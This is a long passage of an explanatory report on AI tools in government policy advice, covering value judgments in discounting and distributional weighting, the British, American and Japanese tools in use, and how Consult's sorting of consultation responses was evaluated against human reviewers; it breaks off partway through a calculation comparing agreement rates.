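# Governing AI tools that advise on public policy

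## Where do value judgments enter a policy analysis?

Government agencies in several countries use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help prepare policy advice. Officials use them to summarize thousands of consultation responses, or to compare options before a minister chooses. An advisory tool is software of this kind that produces analysis, summaries or recommendations for officials, who make the final decision. Much of the work involves contested trade-offs, where more of one public good means less of another and informed people disagree about which matters more. One example is choosing between spending on hospitals this year and on flood walls whose benefits will come in 2060.

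If a computer system turns down someone's benefit claim, that person loses money but can usually ask for reasons and appeal. Policy advice drafted by an AI tool gives nobody a similar decision to challenge. If a tool drafts a paper on whether to raise fuel duty, an official edits it, a minister reads it, and any slant in the draft goes out under a human name. The slant that matters most here is value skew, a tool's systematic tendency, not chosen by its user, to favour some values, groups or options.

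Analysts made value judgments, and argued over them, long before they had AI tools, so it helps to look at ordinary policy analysis first.

### From problem to recommendation

Policy analysis compares possible government actions before anyone takes them. The basic steps are to define the problem, list options, choose criteria, gather evidence, weight the criteria and recommend something. Official manuals use longer lists. A draft revision of Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget's manual for analysing new federal regulations (OMB, 2023), has separate chapters on the baseline, the need for federal action, alternatives, benefits and costs, distribution, uncertainty and discount rates. Britain's counterpart is *The Green Book* (2013) from HM Treasury, the finance ministry, which last revised it on 28 October 2026. The Treasury describes it as a framework for "objective and impartial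 advice" that does not itself set objectives or make policy decisions. This is a fair account of who decides, but the advice still involves value judgments because every step requires a view about what matters.

Choosing how to describe a problem means deciding whose trouble the government ought to fix. If a town's main road is full every morning, an official can describe the problem as lost time, as dirty air outside the school, or as a road that people without cars cannot cross. All of these may be true, but the chosen description determines what will count as a solution. Value judgments also enter through the baseline, a forecast of what happens if the government does nothing new, because an analyst who takes ten more years of traffic growth as given has partly accepted that growth.

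Value judgments also enter when analysts decide which options to list, and this limits what a minister can choose. The list might include widening a road, adding a bus lane and charging drivers in the morning, but not closing the road to cars. Analysts drop some options because they are illegal or far too expensive. They drop others because they seem politically hopeless, which is a guess about what other people would accept.

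Choosing criteria means deciding which effects count. For the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 US rule on power stations, regulators expected $8.9 billion a year in climate benefits and $20.3 billion a year in health benefits from cleaner air. *Cost-effectiveness of climate regulations depends on non-climate benefits* (Loris, Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) suggests that when side benefits are this large, a rule aimed directly at air quality might be a more efficient way to get them. Someone who cares about the total good done could answer that lives saved as a side effect still count.

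Fairness is a harder criterion because the word covers conflicting aims. In *What is the general Welfare?*, the economist Charles Manski (2025) gives the example of a medical treatment that works better in some groups of patients than in others. A health service can treat every group at the same rate or bring every group to the same outcome, but not both. An analyst who promises to "consider fairness" has not yet specified which of these aims to pursue.

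Assessing evidence is mostly a factual step. Loris and colleagues point out that regulators justified a 2010 vehicle rule with an average fuel price of $5.55 a gallon from 2012 to 2050, while the actual average up to 2024 was $3.83. Errors like that become clear over time. But the analyst makes a value judgment when deciding how strong a finding has to be before relying on it. Suppose a few weak studies link exhaust from the town's road to asthma. If the analyst leaves them out, children may get sick, but including them could lead the town to pay for a bus lane that doesn't improve anyone's breathing. The analyst has to judge which mistake is worse, because the studies can't show that.

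A weight is the importance an analysis gives to one criterion, or to one group's gains, relative to others. When analysts convert everything into money, the weights are built into the prices, and one price can strongly affect the result. An example is the social cost of carbon, which estimates the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Loris and colleagues compared it with the cost of avoiding a ton under 26 US climate rules from 2006 to 2024. With the social cost of carbon at about $64, 60% of the industrial rules cost less per ton than the damage they prevented. At about $195, all of them did. The share rose from 40% to 90% for the power sector and from 18% to 36% for transport. Newer climate science accounts for part of the higher estimate, but the estimate also depends on a value judgment about how much harm to future generations should count, because it converts harm spread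 over generations into a present value.

Finally, someone has to summarize a table of mixed results. One option may do best on average but very badly in a bad year. The Greater London Authority, in *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, explains that the Treasury now treats value for money as a balanced judgement, which no single headline number determines. That seems sensible, but it means two competent analysts can recommend different options from the same table.

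### A worked example

Options A and B cost the government the same amount today. A yields 150 million in year 5, to households on the median income. B yields 300 million in year 25, to households on half the median income at that time. All amounts are in today's prices, and nobody disputes them.

To compare sums that arrive at different times, analysts use a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analysis marks down future costs and benefits. For a gain in year t and a rate r:

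present value = gain / (1 + r)^t

At a 2% discount rate, A is worth 150 / 1.02^5 = 135.9 million and B is worth 300 / 1.02^25 = 182.9 million. At 7%, A is worth 106.9 million and B is worth 55.3 million. B pays twice as much as A but twenty years later, so the two options are worth the same at the rate that doubles a sum in twenty years. Solving (1 + r)^20 = 2 gives about 3.5%.

Up to this point, a pound for a poor household has counted the same as a pound for a household in the middle. That is a value judgment as well, and plenty of economists reject it, on the ground that extra money does more for people who have little. The usual correction is a distributional weight:

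weight = (median income / household's income)^ε

The exponent ε is an elasticity that measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. At ε = 0 every pound counts equally, while at ε = 1 a household on half the median income gets a weight of 2. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, June 2026) gives the Green Book's figure as 1.3, which raises that household's weight to 2^1.3 = 2.46. Multiplying B's present value at 7% by 2.46 gives 136.1 million, so B now beats A at 7% too.

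The facts were the same in every calculation, with the same households receiving the same sums in the same years. The reversal depends on whether the analyst applies weights at all, not on the exact value of ε. Any ε above roughly 0.95 puts B ahead at 7%, and Freeman and Groom give 1 to 1.5 as the plausible range for the UK.

### Where the official numbers come from

Governments fix some of these inputs centrally so that departments do not each choose their own. Britain builds its rate from a formula that economists call the Ramsey Rule:

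r = δ + μg + L

Here δ is pure time preference, the markdown on a benefit merely because it comes later, and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. μ is an elasticity much like ε. It reflects the idea that if people in 2050 are richer, an extra pound will do less for them. L allows for risk. The old British values were δ = 0.5%, μ = 1, g = 2% and L = 1%, which give 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%.

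That is almost exactly the rate at which A and B tie, so small changes in the inputs decide which one wins. Some economists hold that δ should be zero, because being born later is no reason to count for less. With δ at zero, the old formula gives a rate of 3%, which favours B. The Green Book also used 1 for μ and 1.3 for ε, although the two numbers express much the same idea. With δ unchanged, using 1.3 for both raises the rate to 4.1%, at which A wins by 122.7 to 109.9. The belief that money matters less to the rich therefore helps B when the analyst considers who receives the gains, but hurts B when the analyst considers when they arrive.

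Freeman and Groom proposed 1.25 for both elasticities, which would give a household on half the income a weight of about 2.4. They also cut expected growth to 1.5% and took off half a point for the chance of rare economic disasters. Their formula yields 1.875% before risk, which they rounded to 2% after checking it against government bond yields, a survey and foreign guidance. They then added one point for risk. The government adopted the resulting 3% in its October 2026 Budget and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

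American guidance on discount rates has moved back and forth. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, OMB's 2003 circular told agencies to use both 7% and 3%, and the 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and set a rate of 2%, falling to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s. The 7% represents the return on private investment that a rule displaces, and the 3% the rate at which people trade spending now against spending later. In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which told OMB's director to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, quotes the order and mentions a legal objection to it under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. OMB also publishes a table of rates each year under another circular, A-94, but warns that they do not apply to regulatory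 analysis (OMB, 2026).

| Discount rate | A (millions) | B (millions) | Official use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 135.9 | 182.9 | US regulations, 2023 version |
| 3% | 129.4 | 143.3 | UK since October 2026; lower US rate |
| 3.5% | 126.3 | 126.9 | UK from 2003 to October 2026 |
| 7% | 106.9 | 55.3 | Upper US rate |

A British analyst who follows the guidance today, without weights, will favour B, while an American analyst who follows the guidance will run both rates and get opposite answers from them.

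People on each side of the American argument over the discount rate have accused the other of presenting a preference as objective. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative calls the 2% rate evidence-based and widely supported by experts. Broughel (2023), in a comment for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted OMB to admit that any such rate is a "normative policy choice" and to drop the 1.7% then in the draft. Xie records in *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* that OMB went to 2.0% in the final text and kept its advice on distributional weights. Expert opinion was less united than the supporters suggest. One of the draft's nine peer reviewers reported in *What OIRA peer reviewers advised regarding notable proposed updates to Circular A-4* that most of them thought the changes on discounting and distribution ill-advised. Broughel is right that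 the choice is normative, but this applies to 7% as much as to 1.7%, so it gives no reason to prefer the higher rate.

The weights have an even weaker basis. *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) finds no objective way to compare wellbeing between people. Every method of estimating the weights needs strong assumptions, and Hammitt concludes that analysts must choose the weights "judgmentally". Freeman and Groom complain that British departments have applied them unevenly. *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, a Civil Service World commentary on the 2026 Green Book, welcomed the book's firmer guidance to use the weights where they are relevant.

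Few readers of the final advice see the value judgments behind it. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a roundtable from November 2026, the consultant Stuart Mealing says that people outside economics tend to treat discounting as a "dry mathematical constant in a spreadsheet". Mealing, who has seen how a committee on rare-disease treatments reaches its decisions, thinks discounting underlies every trade-off such a committee makes.

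### How a language model comes to its answers

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, repeatedly calculating which word or part of a word is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. The model picks up facts, habits and assumptions that were common in that text. In the next stage, post-training, people or other models compare candidate answers, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Its answers then also reflect the raters' preferences and the company's written guidelines. An agency or its supplier can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question, such as "follow the Green Book" or "always give three options". Finally, the user's wording can slant the answer. "Is B worth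 the wait?" and "Does B justify a delay of twenty years?" require the same calculation but can produce differently slanted replies. Most tools also choose among likely words partly at random, so the same question can produce two different answers.

If an official asks such a tool whether A or B is the better buy without naming a discount rate, the tool still has to use one. If its training text ends before October 2026, the British rate of 3.5% will appear in more than twenty years of documents and the new 3% rate in hardly any. The text will also include American documents that use 2%, 3% and 7%, as well as the A-94 tables. The answer may name the rate used, or it may say only that B offers better long-term value. In the second case, an official who doesn't know enough about discounting to ask for the rate will have accepted a position on how much future costs and benefits are worth today.

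Value judgments also enter at steps that involve no numbers. A request to "summarise the options for the main road" leaves the tool to define the problem, choose which options to list and set the criteria for comparing them. A junior analyst would fill those gaps too, but a manager can ask the analyst to explain those choices. A model will also give reasons when asked, but these may not describe what shaped its first answer. Researchers can measure whether models lean the same way each time, but whether a model could fill such gaps neutrally depends partly on what "neutral" would mean.

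### Can analysts leave the values to politicians?

A traditional view in economics and in the civil service is that analysts supply the facts and politicians supply the values. Manski quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1947 that economists may properly examine the consequences of value judgments "whether or not they are shared by the theorist". On this view, the worked example poses no problem, because the analyst can run A and B at several rates, with and without weights, and give the minister the full table of results.

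The philosopher Richard Rudner attacked this division of labour in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. If Rudner is right, scientists have to make this value judgment during their work and cannot leave it to politicians.

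Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting it, and let whoever has to act weigh the stakes. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who settles on a probability of 0.8 is still accepting a claim on incomplete evidence.

Heather Douglas applied the argument to regulation, first in a 2000 paper and then in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). In one of Douglas's cases, pathologists looked at the same liver slides from rats fed dioxin and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as cancerous favours tighter rules than counting them as healthy, but the regulator who later reads the summary does not see how they were classified. Douglas holds that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough but may never replace evidence.

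I think Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) is the best modern defence of value-free advice against this view.

Betz argues that advisers can hedge a claim until no reasonable person doubts it, and that the remaining risk of error is then too small to require a value judgment. They can write "between 5 and 40 extra cases a year", for example, instead of "20". This works very well for discount rates, because rerunning the formula takes no real effort. Elsewhere, a range wide enough to be safe may be useless to a minister who must decide within days, and someone still has to choose which uncertainties to report.

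Manski is also less comfortable than Samuelson was, because economists never receive a clear statement of society's values. They conjecture one, partly for mathematical convenience, and Manski worries that it is often far from what people want.

Instead of a grid, Freeman and Groom want one official rate for any given risk and time span, with no sensitivity tests, because they think a present value should reflect the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. For projects that span generations, they want analysts to show the undiscounted gains year by year, so that ministers can debate fairness separately. A single rate hides some disagreement that a grid would reveal, but an identifiable institution chooses it in public and has to defend it, whereas under the grid the minister chooses. Neither arrangement allows an analyst to quietly pick 7%, or an official to pass on a tool's answer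 without knowing which rate it used.

Both arrangements work for values that analysts can express as numbers. Neither helps much with the wording of the problem or the list of options, because analysts have no rate to publish and no second run to compare. On those choices, Rudner and Douglas have the stronger argument.

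## Which parts of policy analysis do governments now give to language models?

Governments use language models mainly for the reading that comes before policy advice. Officials use them to search laws and debates, summarize long documents and sort consultation responses. Much less published evidence covers later steps, such as listing options and drafting recommendations, although many officials now have chat tools that can do both.

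Announcements are a poor guide to what officials do with these tools. The British government presented an agreement with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as a central part of its AI plans, but Lagonsin (2026), in *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months*, reported from freedom of information material that the responsible department had run no trials under it. The table therefore gives the latest stage each tool's owner has reported. "Beta" means real users have the tool while its makers are still testing it.

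| Task | Tool | Who runs it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching legislation | Lex | Incubator for AI, UK | Live |
| Summarizing documents | DBT Assist | UK business department | In use |
| Reviewing files on major projects | Scout | Incubator for AI, for the UK infrastructure authority | Beta |
| Sorting consultation responses | Consult | Incubator for AI, UK | Beta, with a waiting list |
| Sorting consultation responses | Consultation Analysis Tool | UK Department for Transport | In use on some consultations |
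| Anticipating parliamentary reaction | Parlex | Incubator for AI, UK | In use at the centre of government |
| Checking advice to ministers | Submissions Checker | UK business department | In use |
| Drafting parliamentary answers | Application on GENAI | Digital Agency, Japan | Prototype |
| General chat and drafting | GENAI | Digital Agency, Japan | Large-scale pilot |
| General chat and drafting | Pair | Open Government Products, Singapore | In use |

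### Searching and summarizing

Several of the British tools belong to Humphrey, a set built by the Incubator for AI, a team of technologists inside government. The team's project list, *Building better government*, describes Lex as a way to search 1.5 million sections of legislation and 63,000 court cases in plain English. Officials can connect Lex to a chatbot, which answers with citations to the original law.

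The incubator also built Redbox, a secure chat tool for drafting and brainstorming that more than 6,000 officials used. The team closed it in 2025 because departments could by then get Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. The business department, then known as DBT, had already developed its own version, which it now calls DBT Assist. In an official record, the department listed summaries of "lengthy policy documents, reports, or briefings" among the tool's suitable uses, and it told users to keep a person in charge of any decision. That person may still depend on the tool, because an official who reads only the summary can't tell which objections it left out.

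Evaluations can come out too late to be useful. The Department for Business and Trade tested Redbox from December 2024 to March 2025, but the evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), was not published until 28 September 2026. By then the tool had a new name, and a new department had replaced the one that ran the trial.

Reviewers at the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority use Scout to help check whether large projects, from railways to national IT systems, are on course. Scout summarizes the hundreds of documents behind a project and also picks out potential risks. The reviewers still write the assessment, but the tool influences which risks they look at first.

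Japan and Singapore have chosen more general tools. Singapore's Pair is a chat assistant that public officers use for drafting, summaries and research. In Japan, the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI* describes a service that about 180,000 staff across all ministries should be able to use during fiscal 2026. The agency calls this a large-scale pilot. The figure includes everyone expected to have access, whether or not they use the service for policy work.

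### Sorting consultation responses

Sorting consultation responses is the best-documented use. British central government receives about 23 million answers to consultation questions a year, and the incubator estimates that analysing them by hand takes 75,000 working days and costs £20 million. The work is mostly thematic analysis, which means sorting free text into a set of themes. Consult does the first sort, and officials look through the results on a dashboard. When DSIT, the science and technology department, published the first live evaluation of Consult in May 2025, it promised that officials would always review the themes and the sorting.

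The incubator first tested Consult on live responses in February 2025, for a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. UK Government's *Innovation and prototyping* reports that Consult has now processed 38 live consultations in 10 departments, and that the government plans to offer it to every central department from 2027, subject to further testing. According to the incubator's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the government runs around 500 consultations a year, so Consult's total is less than a tenth of one year's work. The same page says the incubator is not accepting new consultations for now, because demand exceeds capacity, according to the official sign-up notice, *Consult* (2026). Consult is therefore a large trial, and most British consultations are still analysed without it.

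Horton (2026), in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, reported that the Department for Transport (DfT) had rolled out its own Consultation Analysis Tool, which runs on Google's Gemini models. The department holds about 55 consultations a year, and a single consultation can receive more than 100,000 free-text responses. Highways Magazine's *DfT eyes annual savings AI consultation analysis tool* reported that the department had used the tool on four consultations, with 200,000 responses in total. The department put the saving so far at £0.5 million, and estimated that the tool cuts the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation by 50–70%. DfT evaluated the tool with the Alan Turing Institute, the research body that helped build it.

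Local government is at an earlier stage. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the English housing and local government ministry (MHCLG), describes a pilot that uses AI to group and summarize consultation responses to councils' local plans, which set out where building may go. The aim is to give planning officers more time for judgement. Grouping also takes judgement, because an officer has to decide whether "too many houses" and "no room at the school" are one complaint or two.

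Under the notice-and-comment process in the United States, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and is legally required to answer the significant ones. At least seven federal agencies report using AI on these comments. Agencies also list their AI uses in yearly inventories. The Brookings study *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than the year before. Among uses for which agencies reported a stage of development, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet started. The inventories are incomplete because some offices are unsure what to report. They also leave out anything introduced by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

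### Anticipating parliamentary reaction

Parlex searches the record of the British parliament, including debates, written questions and committee hearings. *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis*, the incubator's description of the tool, says Parlex gives policy teams an idea of how Parliament might react to a policy "if it were debated tomorrow", so that they can prepare for opposition before they propose it. In the tool's official record, DSIT claims only that past positions provide context for current decisions.

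The Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office have had Parlex since November 2025, and the incubator reports more than 700 active users. The published evidence that it works is limited. In interviews, three users needed one to three minutes to research a member of parliament with Parlex, and guessed that this would have taken 30 to 60 minutes without it. The interviews measured speed, so they can't show whether Parlex's forecasts are right.

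The accuracy of Parlex's forecasts matters because analysts drop options that look politically hopeless. If Parlex overestimates the opposition to closing a road to cars, a team might leave that option out, and the minister would never consider it. A good forecast could also lead officials to reconsider an option they had wrongly dismissed.

### Options, advice and rules

None of the tools in the table is designed mainly to list policy options, but some officials ask general chat tools for ideas. In a trial of Copilot, DBT (2025) had staff keep diaries of their use. Copilot saved them time on drafting, summarizing research, transcribing meetings, searching for information and "brainstorming ideas", and 72% were satisfied with it. Brainstorming could mean listing alternatives to a fuel duty rise, or just finding a title for a slide.

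Officials at the UK Ministry of Justice used AI to help write the ministry's plan for adopting AI. The first version was polished but, as the Ministry of Justice (2025) admits, it tried to do everything and "hadn't accounted for tough choices". It also hadn't tested how ambitious ministers wanted to be. This is a single anecdote, and human first drafts often have the same fault. But the draft was weakest on the contested trade-offs that a minister most needs to see, and its polish could have hidden this from a hurried reader.

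The clearest sign of AI in advice to ministers comes from the British business department, where the Submissions Checker criticizes drafts of submissions, the papers that ask a minister for a decision, before they reach the minister. In Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, a policy adviser praises the way it "challenges the clarity of argument and evidence bases". Dennen and Chernbumroong also mention officials who put AI-generated summaries into submissions, and point out that the official's name is on the result. They don't say how many submissions were involved or whether ministers know which sentences came from the tool. The checker also needs some standard for how much evidence is enough, a judgement that Rudner and Douglas thought no analyst could avoid.

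Some tools are built to reflect an official view. Government Communications' *The People Factor* describes Assist, which helps press and campaign staff in more than 200 British public bodies. Its makers embedded the profession's frameworks and policies in its answers. Choosing these was also a value judgement, but the organisation responsible made it deliberately and can change it.

Governments disagree about whether AI should draft answers to parliament. Irish departments let civil servants use certain AI tools but forbid them to generate answers with AI, according to Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs or the media* (TDs are members of the lower house). Japan's Digital Agency, by contrast, released a prototype on 30 October 2026 that helps officials draft answers to questions in the Diet, the national parliament. The Irish rule requires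 a person to write the answer, but a model may still influence it if an official can summarize a file with an approved tool and then write from the summary. Some US agencies plan to go further by using AI to draft or repeal rules.

Nobody appears to have published a count, in any of these countries, of how much advice to ministers contains AI-written text. Public registers describe AI tools but not the papers officials write with them. The Scottish Government (2026) declined to answer most of a freedom of information request about its use of AI because finding the material would cost too much. Broad adoption figures don't measure AI's use in advice either. Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* quotes a public relations firm on the findings, and its headline could be true even if each department used AI only to take minutes.

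### How much of the use is official?

Besides the official tools, many public workers use AI that their employer never gave them. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain). Overall, 68% had used generative AI at work, meaning AI that writes text or makes images. In the UK the figure was 55%, up from 22% in the team's 2023 survey.

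| Region | Respondents | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 999 | 55% | 36% |
| US | 950 | 70% | 32% |
| EU | 568 | 65% | 19% |
| South Africa | 845 | 84% | just over 50% |

The gap between the last two columns gives a minimum for unofficial use. In the EU sample, 65% of respondents had used generative AI and 19% reported that their organisation had adopted AI. Even if all of that 19% were users, at least 46% of the sample had used generative AI without reporting that their organisation had adopted any. The same subtraction gives minimums of 38% in the US and 19% in the UK. Some of these people may not have known what their employer had approved.

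The sample poorly represents people who write policy advice. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and did not weight the results to match each country's workforce. About 63% of respondents had frontline jobs, and more than half worked in education or healthcare. The closest group to policy staff, people in "legislation and governance", made up 8% of respondents. That group included only about 50 people from the EU, of whom 57% had used some kind of AI and 16% said their organisation had adopted it. The survey took place in March 2025, but the results came out in November 2026, so current use is probably higher.

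More than 70% of the generative AI users wrote emails with it, and over half used it to read, review or edit documents. ChatGPT was the most common tool, ahead of Copilot and Gemini. Only 8% of the British respondents had heard of the government's framework for using generative AI, more than a year after its publication. If an official pastes an options paper into a personal ChatGPT account, the department has no record of the question and no control over the system prompt. A manager who later finds a slant in the paper may not think to check whether an AI tool caused it.

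### Who supplies the models?

Governments build many of the tools themselves, but usually on top of a model from an American company. Ten of eleven AI tools at the Cabinet Office relied on US models, according to a freedom of information answer reported by Computer Weekly on 5 November 2026. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that Consult, Lex, Parlex and Redbox were built on American models, in *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance on big tech*. One critic in that article argued that a government can't effectively regulate these companies while building them into its own workings.

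A more immediate worry is losing access to the models. In a July 2026 report, a House of Commons committee concluded that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for technology that its economy and security need, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The committee cited US restrictions on the latest models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and later limits on OpenAI's.

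Relying on a few suppliers can also make value skew more widespread and harder to detect. When human analysts in five departments lean different ways, their errors partly cancel out, and a colleague elsewhere may notice one. If all five departments use the same model, any slant from its post-training can appear in all five sets of papers, and comparing the departments' drafts won't reveal it.

Japan is trying to widen its choice of models. Its Digital Agency announced a collaboration with OpenAI in October 2025, and in July 2026 it began trials of Japanese models on a Japanese cloud service. Departments can also self-host, which means running a model on computers they control. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025), written by a data scientist at the British business department, discusses this approach. A department with its own copy can keep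 working if the supplier withdraws the model, but unless it retrains that copy, it also keeps any slant left by the developer's post-training.

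## How faithfully do AI tools report what the public said?

Consult and the Department for Transport's Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) seem to agree with human reviewers about as often as human reviewers agree with each other. But in most published tests, reviewers saw the tool's answer before giving their own, which tends to raise measured agreement. The tests also provide little evidence of how well the tools report rare opinions, which are the easiest to lose when thousands of responses are condensed into a few pages for a minister.

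### How the two tools sort responses

Both tools work in two stages. A language model first builds a list of themes for each consultation question. It then goes through the responses one by one and records which themes each expresses, a step called theme mapping.

The official record for *Consult* divides this work into six tasks:

1. The model adds background from the consultation document to each question, so that the question makes sense on its own.
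2. It labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It reads the responses in batches, grouped by those labels, and lists the themes in each batch.
4. It merges themes that overlap.
5. It rewords the themes to remove language that implies a stance.
6. It maps the final themes to each response and gives a reason for each choice.

In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, for example, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

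Before the sixth task, the policy team reviews a long list of themes and decides which to use. It can also add, edit or remove themes. After the mapping, reviewers can open a response and change which themes Consult has ticked. Officials then write the consultation report.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar method. CAT reads the responses several times, shuffling them each time, because a model may treat a response differently depending on its position in a long text. It then merges the themes from these readings. It also lists "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that could matter for policy. To map themes to responses, CAT runs the model several times and attaches a theme to a response only if most runs produce that match.

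Officials using CAT must read a random sample of responses and compare it with the list of themes, which takes one to five hours per 100 responses. They don't have to check how responses are mapped to themes, because the department thinks their time is better spent on the themes themselves and the final report.

Reviewing themes lets officials correct the model, but it also lets them influence what the public appears to have said. CAT's reviewers may remove themes "deemed unimportant from a policy perspective". If many people object to a road scheme for a reason the department considers irrelevant, an official could delete that reason before anyone counts it. Officials could also do this when they sorted responses by hand, but CAT asks them to justify each final theme in a comment that colleagues can read later.

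### Precision, recall and F1

The evaluations mostly report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose) and recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found).

Suppose someone responds to a consultation on cosmetic procedures, and a reviewer finds four themes in the response: cost, safety, training and age limits. The tool finds cost, safety and advertising. The two lists share two themes, so:

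precision = 2 / 3 = 0.67

recall = 2 / 4 = 0.50

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 0.57

F1 is 1 when two lists match perfectly and 0 when they have nothing in common. Evaluators calculate it for each response and then average the scores. Swapping the tool and the reviewer doesn't change the score, so F1 can also measure how closely two people agree.

CAT's raw agreement rates of 93% to 98% are less informative than its F1 scores. Raw agreement is higher because it counts every yes-or-no decision, including those where the tool and the reviewer agree that a theme is absent. If the list has 20 themes and a response expresses two of them, a tool that finds none still agrees with the reviewer on the other 18, so its raw agreement is 90% even though its F1 is 0.

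The F1 score for themes doesn't measure whether the tool correctly identified which side a person was on. With a neutral theme such as "effects on small clinics", the tool can assign the right theme and still label an opponent as a supporter. In an early test of Consult, its labels for agreement and disagreement matched a senior adviser's about 85% of the time, similar to the human reviewers' performance.

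### What happened when reviewers corrected Consult

TechMarketView's *Public consultation AI tool trialled by UK government* (2025) reported that Consult processed more than 2,000 responses to six open questions in the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and that officials reviewed and refined the themes. Reviewers then corrected Consult's mapping of responses to themes. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reported that Consult scored an F1 of 0.76 and that reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per response. The test did not measure how much two people would disagree about the same response, so it is hard to know how good 0.76 is.

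Most corrections concerned a few themes. The Incubator for AI sees this as helpful because officials can find and fix a difficult theme early. But if nobody does, the count for that theme could be badly wrong even though the average score looks fine. Officials also found approving the list of themes mentally demanding, according to *Insights*, the incubator's page of evaluations. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, a summary of the Scottish report, lists better detection of missing themes among the improvements needed.

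Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a much larger test, in which 125 people checked 87,738 responses to 17 questions from the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on disability benefits. In the first phase, two reviewers separately corrected Consult's mapping of each response in a set of 1,000 per question. In the second phase, one reviewer did this for each of the other 70,738 responses.

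In the first phase, the two reviewers chose identical themes for 65% of responses, with an F1 of 0.710 between them. In the second phase, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged 73% of the time, for an F1 of 0.816. The incubator concluded that Consult's mapping matched the reviewers' mappings more closely than those mappings matched each other.

Policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the two phases, which weakens this comparison. Clearer themes are easier for anyone to apply, so two reviewers might also have agreed more in the second phase, but the incubator didn't measure that.

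The incubator separately tested the responses that came through a campaign on another website. In the first phase, Consult's F1 scores against the two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the reviewers' score of 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, Consult scored about 0.86. Better themes may explain much of this increase, but the reviewers may also have made fewer corrections. Either way, a score from one phase is a poor benchmark for a score from the other.

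In the second phase, reviewers correcting Consult's work added 19,047 themes to responses and removed 6,498, so they found Consult more likely to miss a point than to add one that wasn't there. They also marked 4.5% of responses, about 3,200, as making a substantive point that fitted none of the listed themes.

The errors barely changed the order of the common themes. Among 140 themes that appeared in at least 5% of responses to a question, themes moved half a place on average after the corrections, and only four moved more than two places. This is useful evidence for a minister who wants to know the main objections. The incubator excluded rarer themes from the calculation because small changes in their counts can move them many places.

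An earlier test, described in the official record, also compared Consult with people. Two policy advisers each sorted 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser decided the correct answers. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the two advisers, although it used an older model and the scoring gave no credit for partial matches. The people made procedural errors in almost 2.5% of responses, such as skipping one or putting a label in the wrong place.

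### Does 83% against 55% show that Consult beats people?

The most widely publicized result comes from the Independent Water Commission's review of water regulation in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reported that the AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts took 22 hours to check the results. Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

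These two numbers measure different things because Consult had two chances to match someone, while each expert group had only one. A fair comparison would use the rate at which Consult matched a single group.

The two published figures limit what that rate can be. Assume that agreement is transitive, so if Consult gives the same themes as both groups, the groups also agree with each other. Let a be the share of responses on which all three agree. Consult then matches exactly one group on 83% − a of responses. Averaged over the two groups, its rate is:

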